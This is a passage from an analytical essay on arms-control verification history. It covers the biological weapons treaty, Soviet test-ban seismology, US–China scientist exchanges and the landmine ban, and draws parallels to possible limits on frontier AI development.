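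In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory, while Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Meselson studied the evidence and said in the 1980s that the meat explanation was plausible. He was wrong. After President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible, Meselson took a team to the city to investigate. Their findings, published in 1994, showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day, and that animals had died along the same line much further out.

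His main argument had been about poorer countries, where the record is better but still mixed. Iraq built biological weapons in the 1980s, and South Africa ran a secret programme although it had joined the convention. But no country is known to have relied on biological weapons as a substitute for nuclear ones, which was his fear. It is hard to say how much the treaty contributed, because biological weapons are also difficult to control and disgust most people.

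The United States was probably no worse off for keeping its promise. Its nuclear forces still deterred a Soviet attack, and an American germ arsenal would not have stopped Biopreparat. But most limits on frontier AI would be different, because a country that slows down alone gives up something it wants.

### The search for a way to check

A biological weapons factory is much harder to identify than a missile base. The same tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, workers can sterilise it in hours, and a few frozen tubes are enough to restart production. After the Cold War, Britain, the United States and Russia agreed to visit each other's sites, but the visits ended within a few years in disputes over access.

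From 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required countries to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to them, and allow investigations when another member suspected a violation. The George W. Bush administration rejected the protocol in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. American officials said it would not catch a country determined to cheat and would expose trade secrets and secret work on defence against biological weapons.

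In Statecraft, Meselson gives a different explanation. He blames the drug industry's trade association, which he says opposed visits without consulting the heads of the companies. After the collapse, he had lunch with Roy Vagelos, whom he remembers as chief executive of Merck, though Vagelos had retired in 1994. Vagelos told him that drug companies would have welcomed verification, because a drug's price depends on research and trials and hardly at all on how it is made, and because a rival who copied the process would end up in court.

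Vagelos's argument is persuasive for factories, but he also said that no company would let inspectors into its research laboratories, where somebody could design a new weapon without producing any of it. One retired executive's opinion also doesn't show what the whole industry would have accepted. And the Bush administration had its own objections, which support from drug companies would not have removed.

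The members did not seriously return to the subject until December 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the convention, with compliance and verification on its agenda. In December 2024 the group failed to agree even on creating two modest bodies, one to advise on science and the other to help countries cooperate. It decides by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

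Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". He didn't explain how it would work. Software might detect unusual purchases or a laboratory that suddenly stopped publishing, but someone would still have to inspect in person, and the convention gives nobody the right to do so.

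The working group had hoped to finish by the end of 2025, but its work continued into 2026. Its report is due at the convention's next review conference, which must take place by the end of 2027. Until the members agree on something else, a staff of about four people in Geneva supports a treaty with more than 185 members. Any promise by Washington and Beijing to renounce AI-made biological weapons would face the same verification problem.

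## How scientists helped verify test bans, in Kazakhstan and with China

Bans on nuclear tests are easier to verify than bans on biological weapons, but in the 1980s Washington and Moscow could not agree on what the tremors from underground explosions showed. In 1986 an American environmental group tried to settle the dispute by placing its own instruments in Soviet Kazakhstan. In the 1990s American scientists also worked with China's nuclear weapons designers, until a congressional committee accused China of stealing secrets. Both efforts are relevant to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which neither the United States nor China has ratified.

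### A private deal in Moscow

The 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests. In 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits these tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Nixon's defence secretary had insisted on a limit that high, and it hardly affected American plans. The Senate did not approve the treaty for 16 years. Both governments said they were complying, but the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations (van der Vink and Paine, *The Politics of Verification*, 1993).

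Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. That August he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined. Reagan declined, and his officials said that the United States needed to keep testing and that nobody could reliably verify a ban.

Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, could take an idea straight to Gorbachev. The two had been friends since they were students, and Velikhov had gone with him to London in 1984 to meet Margaret Thatcher, according to *An appreciation* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025). Velikhov had also discussed arms control with Americans for years through Pugwash and its Soviet–American study group. In October 1985, at a conference in Copenhagen on Niels Bohr's idea of an open world, he told the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel that Moscow would let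 foreigners set up seismometers around its main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The other Soviet site, in the Arctic, was already within good range of instruments in Norway.

Thomas Cochran was already promoting monitoring stations in both countries. He was a nuclear physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), which was best known for environmental work. In May 1986 he presented his plan in Moscow to Velikhov, who had just returned from the burning reactor at Chernobyl. On 28 May the NRDC and the Academy signed an agreement to put three stations near each country's main test site. The aim was to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban, according to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). The Soviet scientists' stations in Nevada would be on land the American government did not own, as the Los Angeles Times' *UC San Diego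 Seismologists* reported.

Velikhov urged the Americans to come within about a month, without waiting for Soviet scientists to get the same access in Nevada. They opened the first station on 9 July. Some members strongly opposed this one-sided openness when the Politburo discussed the project, but the Americans were soon at work. This account comes from four scientists who worked with Velikhov and admire him, including Cochran and von Hippel. Even so, it is hard to see how an American group could have set up instruments near a secret Soviet site unless somebody close to Gorbachev had arranged it.

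The Soviet leadership also wanted publicity. The party ordered an interview with Velikhov in Pravda and a television report from one of the stations. One of the American seismologists told the Los Angeles Times that he strongly suspected the Soviets had reasons "other than just scientific", but thought the team could do valuable experiments anyway.

### How Washington reacted

The Reagan administration did not stop the Americans from going, but it made the return visit difficult. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that in October officials refused to let Soviet scientists see the station sites in Nevada because the scientists did not represent their government. Velikhov told reporters that the project was private because Washington had not proposed joint work, according to the press report *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*. That was only partly fair, because in July 1985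 Reagan had invited Soviet experts to bring instruments to Nevada and measure an American test, and Moscow had not accepted.

Congress was more welcoming. On 8 August 1986 Representative Edward Markey held up the first recording from Kazakhstan on the floor of the House. The House then voted for a one-year halt to American tests above one kiloton, provided the Soviet Union continued its own halt. House Democratic leaders dropped the measure in October, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik.

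The Soviet authorities also set limits. Another Los Angeles Times report (1986) said that in July they had not decided whether the Americans could record Soviet tests once the halt ended, and that Cochran suspected they did not want anyone to measure the explosions precisely. When Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, the authorities had the American instruments switched off during the explosions. The project had shown that Moscow would accept foreign seismometers, but not yet that it would let them record nuclear explosions, as verifying a test ban would require.

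The scientists set off their own explosions instead. In September 1987 American and Soviet teams fired three large chemical charges in Kazakhstan to see how sensitive the stations were and how well high-frequency waves travelled through the local rock. In April 1988, ten tons of TNT went off under the Black Rock Desert in Nevada as part of the same effort.

### Why a Soviet test looked too big

Any explosion near 150 kilotons is easy to detect from abroad. The dispute was about measuring its yield, the energy it releases. Seismologists measure the first waves to reach stations around the world, called P waves, and average the results into a magnitude. They then convert the magnitude to a yield with a formula:

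magnitude = *a* + *b* × log(yield)

Magnitude is a logarithm, so one extra unit means ground motion ten times as large. In the formula, *b* is how quickly magnitude rises with yield, and *a* depends heavily on the test site. The Americans had derived their formula from explosions in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of a P wave's energy, but the cooler rock under Kazakhstan lets most of it through, so the same bomb produces a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan.

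The American government kept its constants secret, but seismologists have published others. A common formula for Semipalatinsk has *a* = 4.45 and *b* = 0.75, with the yield in kilotons. Explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons have magnitudes about 0.35 lower in Nevada than at Semipalatinsk, by one estimate, which gives Nevada an *a* of 4.10.

Suppose a Soviet test had a yield of 113 kilotons, well within the limit. The logarithm of 113 is 2.053, so the magnitude would be 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.053, or about 5.99. An analyst using the Nevada formula would subtract 4.10 from 5.99 and divide by 0.75 to get 2.52, which is the logarithm of 331. The legal test would therefore seem to be more than twice the limit. By this method, any Soviet test above about 51 kilotons would look like a violation.

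Americans had known about this error since 1965, when they exploded an 80-kiloton bomb called LONGSHOT in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons. Government analysts therefore subtracted a correction from Soviet magnitudes, but they disagreed about how large it should be. For the same 113-kiloton test, the choice makes a big difference:

| Correction to the magnitude | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
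| None | 331 kilotons |
| 0.20 | 179 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 113 kilotons |

An analyst who used the middle figure would correct for most of the difference between the sites and still report a violation. In 1986 the CIA adopted a larger correction, which lowered its estimates by about a fifth, but the administration did not withdraw its accusation.

The treaty required each country, after ratification, to give the other the yields of two tests from every geologically distinct area, so that both could work out *a* for themselves. But the United States did not ratify, and the two governments exchanged the data only in June 1988. Senators had hesitated to approve the treaty because they doubted the measurements, which were uncertain partly because the data would be exchanged only after ratification.

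Even a correct formula leaves some random error. A country that tested at exactly 150 kilotons every time would appear to break the limit in about half its tests. Van der Vink and Paine found that a few Soviet tests still seemed too large after the best correction, but all fell within the expected scatter. Paine worked for the NRDC, so he had an interest in this conclusion. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which had no such interest, reached much the same conclusion in 1988.

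Van der Vink and Paine argue that the administration used the uncertainty as an excuse because it wanted to keep testing new weapons. The record partly supports them. Reagan and George H. W. Bush opposed a complete ban for other reasons, and more accurate measurements of large tests would not have changed their minds. But some senators had genuine doubts about Soviet compliance, and an opponent of a ban could be right about a flaw in the measurements.

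### The joint experiment of 1988

The administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole several metres from the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable, starting from the end nearest the bomb, and equipment on the surface sends electrical pulses along it to measure how quickly it shortens. A more powerful explosion produces a faster shock wave. The Science article *Test ban compliance* presented CORRTEX as the alternative to distant seismometers, which it described as too inaccurate for checking the 150-kiloton limit.

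CORRTEX avoids the problem of the rock deep under Kazakhstan, but it requires foreigners to work beside a nuclear weapon before it explodes. It also works only if the host announces the test, so it could check a limit on the size of declared explosions but could not detect secret ones. Verifying a complete ban would still depend on seismology.

In 1987 both governments sent specialists from their weapons laboratories to Geneva to help the diplomats. They decided to try the competing methods on real explosions, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Reagan and Gorbachev endorsed the plan at their Washington summit that December. On 17 August 1988, Soviet scientists were in Nevada to measure an American explosion, according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988). On 14 September, Americans measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk,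 less than two years after American officials kept Velikhov's colleagues away from three seismometer sites.

In another statement that day, the White House said the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and not intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). Seismic methods also worked well. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom used seismic waves to estimate the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements. Their uncertainty factor of 1.28 meant there was roughly a two-in-three chance that the true figure lay between 88 and 145 kilotons. They concluded that the Soviet Union had probably been keeping to the treaty.

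The governments then wrote rules that allowed inspections, seismic stations in the host country and on-site measurements of the largest tests. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September 1990. The last Soviet test came a month later, so American inspectors never used the new rules on a Soviet explosion. Still, the two countries had tested rival verification methods on the same explosions, which nobody has yet done with methods for checking AI training.

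### What the stations in Kazakhstan changed

The NRDC project is a plausible example of an outside effort changing what a government would allow. After July 1986, American officials could no longer say, as they could for decades before, that Moscow would never admit foreign instruments. The Los Angeles Times noted in *It's Encouraging*, an editorial that summer, that the private deal came shortly before the two governments agreed in principle to discuss how to verify a test ban. The Russian historians Amramina and Pilipenko conclude that non-governmental organisations can sometimes achieve what politicians cannot.

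Its effect on the official experiment is less certain. The White House called the experiment an American initiative, and it tested the method Reagan's officials had wanted from the beginning. The stations may have made it easier for Soviet generals to accept Americans at Semipalatinsk two years later. But Gorbachev was opening military sites for other reasons too, and in 1987 he agreed to let American inspectors check the destruction of Soviet medium-range missiles.

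Von Hippel and colleagues also credit the project with reviving support in Congress for a complete ban. In 1992 Congress ordered a nine-month halt to American tests and an end to all of them by late 1996, unless another country was still testing. Much else had happened in the six years between Markey's seismogram and that law. Two Soviet tests had leaked radioactivity and started a protest movement in Kazakhstan, whose government closed the Semipalatinsk site in 1991. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and Russia and France had stopped testing. The first House vote came so soon after the first recording that the project very probably helped to win it, but the 1992 law owed more to the end of the Cold War.

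### American and Chinese weapons scientists

Velikhov had chaired the Soviet group that met a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences to discuss arms control. In 1988 the same American committee began meeting a group of Chinese scientists. China had few independent experts on nuclear arms, so many of its participants came from the institutes that designed its warheads. The Chinese group was therefore less free to speak than the American one but had better access to influential people. A Chinese weapons designer who understood how seismic monitoring worked could advise the leadership on whether a test ban was safe to sign.

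The American weapons laboratories joined later, at the government's request. In July 1994 Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, asked the Energy Department to set up contacts between American and Chinese laboratory scientists, according to *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998). Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, led the effort. By his account, published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), scientific cooperation between the two countries had ended abruptly after the Communist victory in 1949.

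The Americans taught their counterparts how to keep track of plutonium and enriched uranium. A laboratory that weighs, seals and records its material at every stage can tell when some has gone missing, even if an employee stole it without the guards noticing. In July 1998 the two sides demonstrated such a system at an institute near Beijing. They also worked on techniques for monitoring nuclear tests.

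The United States also gained information. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that Americans visited nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities, including the Lop Nur test site in the north-west. What they learned about the rock and tunnel depths later helped Washington estimate the yields of Chinese tests more precisely. Analysts had lacked the same kind of local information for Semipalatinsk.

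The scientists' best-known joint product is an English–Chinese glossary of about a thousand nuclear security terms, which the two academy groups published in 2008. The nuclear scientists agreed on how to translate each term, whereas the AI teams at Brookings and Tsinghua printed separate definitions. In the following years China led an official project in which the five recognised nuclear powers agreed on definitions of more than 200 terms. The earlier glossary had given Chinese specialists practice, but this does not prove that it led to the official one.

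### Did the exchanges bring China into the test ban?

The main argument that these exchanges had influence is that some of the Chinese nuclear scientists with experience of them later advised or joined China's delegation to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty negotiations, held in Geneva from 1994 to 1996. The Chinese scientists could discuss detection limits and inspections in terms that the Americans understood. The Foreign Service Journal presents the exchanges as part of an American effort to draw China into arms control, which Beijing had previously viewed with intense scepticism.

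The laboratory programme started too late to explain China's decision in principle. In October 1993, nine months before Einhorn's request, China had already promised to work for a treaty by 1996. The academy meetings, which began in 1988, are a more plausible explanation, but *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus* (Medeiros, 2001) traces official US–China discussions of arms control to the early 1980s.

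Beijing also had strong motives of its own. Other governments were condemning its tests, and it did not want to be the country that wrecked a popular treaty. *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy*, from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, lists several other nuclear matters on which China was changing its policy. In 1995, for example, China supported making the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent. It finished a last series of warhead tests on 29 July 1996 and signed the test ban eight weeks later.

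China still gave up a lot by signing. It had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than a thousand, so a ban preserved an American advantage in data. Chinese negotiators resisted letting other countries demand inspections based on evidence from American spy satellites. They won a rule that 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must approve an inspection. The exchanges plausibly helped them work out which terms they could accept, but there is little sign that scientists persuaded China's leaders to give up testing.

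### The Cox report

On 25 May 1999 a House committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, reported that China had stolen secret information on seven American nuclear warheads, including the W88, the most modern. Congress then created a new agency within the Energy Department to run the weapons programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. The committee also alleged that China had used the laboratory exchanges to collect secrets, and the US government cancelled them, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). Relations were already very bad because American aircraft had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May. Beijing responded by suspending official arms-control talks with Washington.

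Marco Di Capua, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, defended the exchanges in *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*. He said that elaborate controls had governed contacts from the start, and that the programme stopped when its benefits to American security were only beginning. *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), a Stanford collection, included a version of his paper alongside wider criticism of the committee's evidence. Wolfgang Panofsky was not a neutral critic either, since he had taken part in the academy's talks with China.

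The chronology supports the laboratory programme's defenders, because the Chinese document that first alarmed American intelligence about the W88 was dated 1988, seven years before the programme began. Prosecutors never charged Wen Ho Lee, the Los Alamos scientist whom the FBI investigated, with espionage, and he eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret data. However, the earlier date does not show that the later visits were harmless, since a skilled visitor can learn a lot from which questions his hosts decline to answer. The people who designed the exchanges had recognised this risk, but the government had never formally weighed it against the benefits, so supporters had little to show a Congress that wanted the contacts to end.

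In 2014 Hui Zhang, a physicist who studies China's nuclear policy, proposed starting again with less sensitive subjects that would help both countries, such as protecting nuclear material.

### The Senate vote

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, however small. India blocked it in the Geneva conference, which worked by consensus, so supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996. The physicians' group IPPNW recalls in *30 years later* (2026) that this was an unusual way to finish a disarmament treaty. Clinton signed on 24 September with the pen Kennedy had used in 1963, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. China signed the same day.

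The treaty cannot come into force until 44 named countries ratify it. The Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents said that very small tests could go undetected and that the United States might one day need to test its ageing warheads. Republicans also disliked Clinton and had given supporters only days to make their case. The vote came less than five months after the Cox report, when few senators wanted to appear trusting towards China.

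Scientists did more to answer the complaint about detection than the one about warheads. A network of seismic, sound and radiation sensors now covers the world, with more than 90% of its 337 planned facilities complete. But better seismology could not satisfy senators who wanted to keep the option of testing. Neither the United States nor China has ratified the test ban, and China may see no reason to do so before the United States does.

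### Accusations and offers in 2026

In October 2025 Trump ordered preparations for the first American nuclear tests since 1992, saying that Russia and China were testing in secret. Both denied it, and Russia said it would test if the United States did. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), 179 countries had ratified the test ban treaty by the end of August 2026, but nine of the 44 whose ratification it needs to take effect had not, including Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, warned that any new test could lead other countries to test too.

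The main American charge against China concerns a suspected explosion in June 2020 with a yield of ten tons. The treaty's network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tons, fifty times as much. If *b* is 0.75, the smaller explosion would move the ground about a nineteenth as much as the larger one. This is a rough guide, because seismologists derived that value of *b* from much larger tests. A country could make a test even harder to detect by exploding the bomb in a large cavity, which can weaken the signal by a factor of up to about 70. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, reported on 1 October that American researchers had blown up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to recognise such a test.

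Christopher Yeaw, the American assistant secretary of state for arms control, repeated the charge at the UN on 8 October and said that the treaty's monitoring could not verify a complete ban. The American mission called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". Yeaw's technical point is sounder than that of the officials who misjudged Soviet yields, because no distant network can rule out every tiny explosion. But it doesn't settle whether China would learn enough from a ten-ton test to matter, or whether American tests would make the United States safer.

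The administration has also been talking to Beijing. In September the Wall Street Journal reported quiet contacts in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, in which American officials proposed using radiation sensors and seismic instruments to check on Chinese testing, according to Kommersant's *WSJ*. In October CNN reported that the two governments had informally discussed visiting each other's weapons laboratories, and that Washington was open to including test sites. One of CNN's sources said the Chinese had raised the idea first, according to Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*. Three days later senior Chinese officials denied proposing any such visits, according to Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). If the visits take place, Americans could see Lop Nur for the first time in more than 25 years.

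Trump, Xi and Putin promised in Shenzhen on 19 November to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The passages that WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* quotes do not mention tests. That month Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban organisation, warned in Kommersant of a "domino effect" if any major nuclear power resumed testing. He was in Namibia, where about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, were rehearsing an inspection of a suspected test site. His inspectors cannot go to Lop Nur or Nevada until the treaty takes effect, which requires the United States and China to ratify it.

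## The landmine ban, a treaty without the great powers

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or trade antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. It needed only 40 ratifications, from any countries, to take effect, whereas a few governments have held up the nuclear test ban for thirty years by not ratifying it. The United States, China and Russia have never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. The campaigners behind it worked with Canada, Austria, Norway and other willing states rather than wait for the great powers.

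### From the minefields to Ottawa

Six aid, medical and human-rights groups founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992, according to its *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). Its coordinator, Jody Williams, recalled in her speech at the treaty's signing, *A Global Ban on Landmines* (Williams, 1997), that the campaign had grown out of the work of people who cleared mines and fitted artificial limbs. They had realised, she said, that this work would never end while armies kept laying mines.

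The campaign had no central office. By 1999 it linked more than 1,200 organisations in 80 countries, which all demanded a total ban but chose their own ways of pressing for it. Williams (1999), in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, argues that this loose structure made the members do the work themselves. She also thinks face-to-face meetings did far more than e-mail to win over governments.

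Survivors spoke for the campaign in many of these meetings. Tun Channareth, who had lost both legs to a mine on the Thai–Cambodian border, accepted the Nobel Peace Prize on the campaign's behalf in 1997. A diplomat arguing that mines saved soldiers' lives might have to do so in front of someone like him. Princess Diana walked through an Angolan minefield in January 1997 and visited survivors in Bosnia in August. She died on 31 August, the day before the final negotiations opened.

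Governments first tried to deal with mines in Geneva by revising the rules attached to a 1980 convention on conventional weapons. They worked by consensus, and the text they adopted on 3 May 1996 restricted some kinds of mine but let armies go on using them. More than 40 states already wanted a total ban, and during the talks the campaign had persuaded some of them to meet as a group. At the group's third meeting, on the day the talks closed, Canada offered to host a strategy conference in the autumn.

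When that conference ended on 5 October, Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, surprised governments by inviting them all to come back before the end of 1997 and sign a ban. Only about 50 had publicly supported one, according to *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998). Williams writes that even the friendly governments were "horrified". But they had just signed a declaration that they wanted a ban, so refusing would have been embarrassing.

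The campaign had brought the friendly governments together before Canada acted, which supports its claim to have made the treaty possible. But Axworthy set the deadline, and Williams, who shared the Nobel Prize, is not a neutral judge of the campaign's role. Maslen and Herby took part too, for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). They also credit the media attention after Diana's death and Jakob Selebi, the South African diplomat who chaired the final talks.

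### Votes instead of consensus

Austria circulated a first draft within weeks of Axworthy's invitation. Governments discussed it in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels. At the Brussels meeting, 97 of the 156 states present signed a declaration supporting a comprehensive ban. Norway then convened the final conference in Oslo and changed the rules so that a two-thirds majority could settle any question on which consensus failed, and only states that had supported the Brussels declaration could vote. Other states could attend as observers, as members of the campaign did.

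The campaign and the ICRC also won a change to the definition. The Geneva text covered mines "primarily" designed to be set off by a person, which would have let an army claim that a mine had some other main purpose. Austria deleted the word from its second draft. In Oslo, Australia got the conference to include improvised devices that work the same way.

The United States had joined the process only that August. It asked for an exception for Korea, where mines help defend the border with the North, and another for antipersonnel mines packed together with anti-tank mines. The conference refused both. One government wanted to allow mines "under exceptional circumstances" of national security, but the others rejected this because it would have undermined the whole treaty.

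Williams writes that the treaty came out stronger than the draft on which the Oslo talks began. It defined landmines more tightly than Austria's first draft but set longer deadlines. Members have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land, while Austria had proposed one year for stocks and five for clearance. The conference adopted the text on 18 September 1997, and 122 governments, including Britain and France, signed it in Ottawa that December, fourteen months after Axworthy's invitation.

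Refusing the Korean exception kept the rule simple, but it helped keep the United States out of the treaty. If the United States had joined with that exception, it would have broken the treaty by sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in 2024. But India, Pakistan and other countries with tense borders would then have wanted exceptions too, and the result might have been little better than the Geneva text.

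### Checking without inspectors

At the Bonn meeting, some governments wanted detailed verification like that in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The ICRC wanted as much checking as possible, but not if arguing over it delayed the ban. It pointed out that governments had largely respected earlier bans on particular weapons, even though those bans had no verification. The final treaty relies mainly on members' annual reports, and a member that suspects another of cheating can ask for an explanation through the UN secretary-general.

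Thailand did this in July 2025, after mines injured its soldiers near the Cambodian border. Cambodia denied laying new mines and said the devices were old. A British mine expert who examined pictures of the mines thought they had been in the ground a few months at most. Cambodia sent its reply to the secretary-general in October, but the exchange did not settle who was right.

The campaign does much of the checking itself. In 1998 it set up the Landmine Monitor, a network of researchers who publish a report on every country's conduct each year. Its editors stress that it is not "a technical verification system or a formal inspection regime". The researchers rely mostly on public information, such as Indian government tenders for mine components. Ukraine officially reported in April 2025 that it made no antipersonnel mines, but the researchers found social media posts by Ukrainian volunteers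 raising money to make 10,000 of them with 3D printers.

This works because mines leave plenty of evidence, including wounded people. Most of what happens inside an AI laboratory leaves no public trace, so a similar group would depend much more on whistleblowers.

### Fewer mines, but not steadily fewer victims

Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Of the 162 members, 157 report that they have no stocks, and 32 have cleared all the mined land they knew of. Greece and Ukraine still hold mines long after their deadlines.

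Researchers recorded about 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and unexploded shells and bombs in 1999, and about 3,500 in 2013. The number then rose sharply with the wars in Syria, Yemen and elsewhere, and was 6,279 in 2024 and 6,929 in 2025. Factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540 of the 2024 casualties, about a quarter of the total but three times as many as in 2020. Improvised mines, which armed groups make themselves, caused 2,077.

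Just over half of the landmine casualties in 2025 were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), casualties in Syria rose by more than half as people went home after the fall of the Assad government. The treaty could not have prevented those casualties unless Syria had joined and cleared its land years earlier. But countries at war are less likely to join, so comparing members with non-members exaggerates the treaty's effect.

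### Did the countries outside change?

Exports provide the best evidence that they did. Nine non-members, including China, Russia and the United States, formally suspended their exports of antipersonnel mines. The Monitor's researchers did not conclusively document any transfer from one state to another between 1999 and the American deliveries to Ukraine, though mine clearers in Afghanistan found hundreds of Iranian mines made in 1999 and 2000. The treaty does not explain all of this restraint. The United States suspended its exports in October 1992, the same month the campaign was founded. Exporters also had fewer sales to lose once most possible customers had promised not to buy.

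More than 50 countries have made antipersonnel mines. By 2025, only 12 still made them or refused to rule it out. Most of those that stopped had joined the treaty, but Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States stopped without joining. In Singapore, which is also not a member, Singapore Technologies Engineering said in 2015 that it no longer designed, made or sold such mines. Norway's state pension fund had excluded the company from its investments in 2002.

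The stockpile figures are much weaker evidence. The campaign estimated in 1999 that non-members held about 160 million mines, and it now thinks they may hold fewer than 50 million. But it had once put China's share at 110 million, and in 2014 China said it had fewer than five million. The difference between those two figures accounts for nearly all of the fall. China may have destroyed many mines, or the original estimate may have been too high.

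Changes in American policy have been easy to reverse. In 2022 President Biden ruled out making or exporting antipersonnel mines, or using them outside Korea. Two years later he sent them to Ukraine. In 2025 the Trump administration dropped the earlier limits on use, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*. Russia has used at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine since 2022, and Myanmar's army has laid mines every year since Landmine Monitor began reporting. Stigma seems to have worked best on governments and companies that already had little use for mines.

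A state's vote at the UN is a poor guide to whether it will join the treaty. In 2024, 173 states voted for the General Assembly's yearly resolution supporting the treaty, and only Russia voted against it. China has voted for the resolution for years but still has not joined the treaty. Egypt and Iran object that governments negotiated the treaty outside the UN. Doing so made a quick agreement possible, but it also gave the two countries a reason to stay out.

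### Five members leave

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the treaty because the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had "significantly increased". Finland followed in April. Its prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat but wanted more freedom to prepare. The withdrawals, the first in the treaty's history, took effect on 27 December 2025 for the three Baltic states, 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February 2026 for Poland.

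Some of these countries' armies had recently advised against leaving. In January 2024 the head of Latvia's forces said that mines did little against armoured troops and that soldiers would have to watch the minefields day and night. In December 2024, three months before the ministers recommended withdrawal, Estonia's commander said that his country could defend itself without leaving the treaty. Both men spoke after Russian minefields had stopped Ukraine's 2023 offensive, so the ministers may have been responding more to political worries, including doubts about American protection, than to new military evidence.

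At least 22 member states objected to the withdrawals or expressed concern, and more than 80,000 Europeans signed a petition against them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025). None of the five countries reversed its decision. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines, and Finland intends to start producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Poland's purchase would equal more than a quarter of all the mines members have destroyed.

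Ukraine could not leave, because no withdrawal can take effect while the departing country is at war. In July 2025 it announced it was suspending the treaty, arguing that Russia's invasion had fundamentally changed the circumstances in which it had joined. The treaty does not allow suspension, and members promised never to use mines "under any circumstances". Several governments have formally objected, but they cannot do much to a country fighting for its survival. Insecurity does not always lead governments to reject the ban, however, and Lebanon joined in 2026 in the middle of a conflict.

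### Cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

Norway used the same method against cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. After the Geneva talks on them failed, Norway invited willing governments to Oslo in February 2007, and 46 of the 49 that came agreed to seek a ban. People injured by cluster munitions actively campaigned for it. Governments adopted the treaty in Dublin in May 2008. It now has 112 members, but the United States, China and Russia have not joined. Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making cluster bombs in 2016, citing weak orders and the political climate. The United States still had a stockpile, and sent some of it to Ukraine in 2023.

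The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons applied the same method to weapons that only nine countries have. At the UN in July 2017, 122 states voted for it, and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons won that year's Nobel Peace Prize. More than 70 states have joined, but none of the nine nuclear powers has. Supporters hope that the stigma around nuclear weapons will grow and that banks will stop financing the manufacturers, as some have. So far no nuclear power has given up a weapon because of the treaty.

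### Could willing states limit AI?

Frontier AI is more like nuclear weapons than landmines in this respect. The Korea Times estimates that a ban on frontier training adopted by every country except the United States and China would cover only about a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity.

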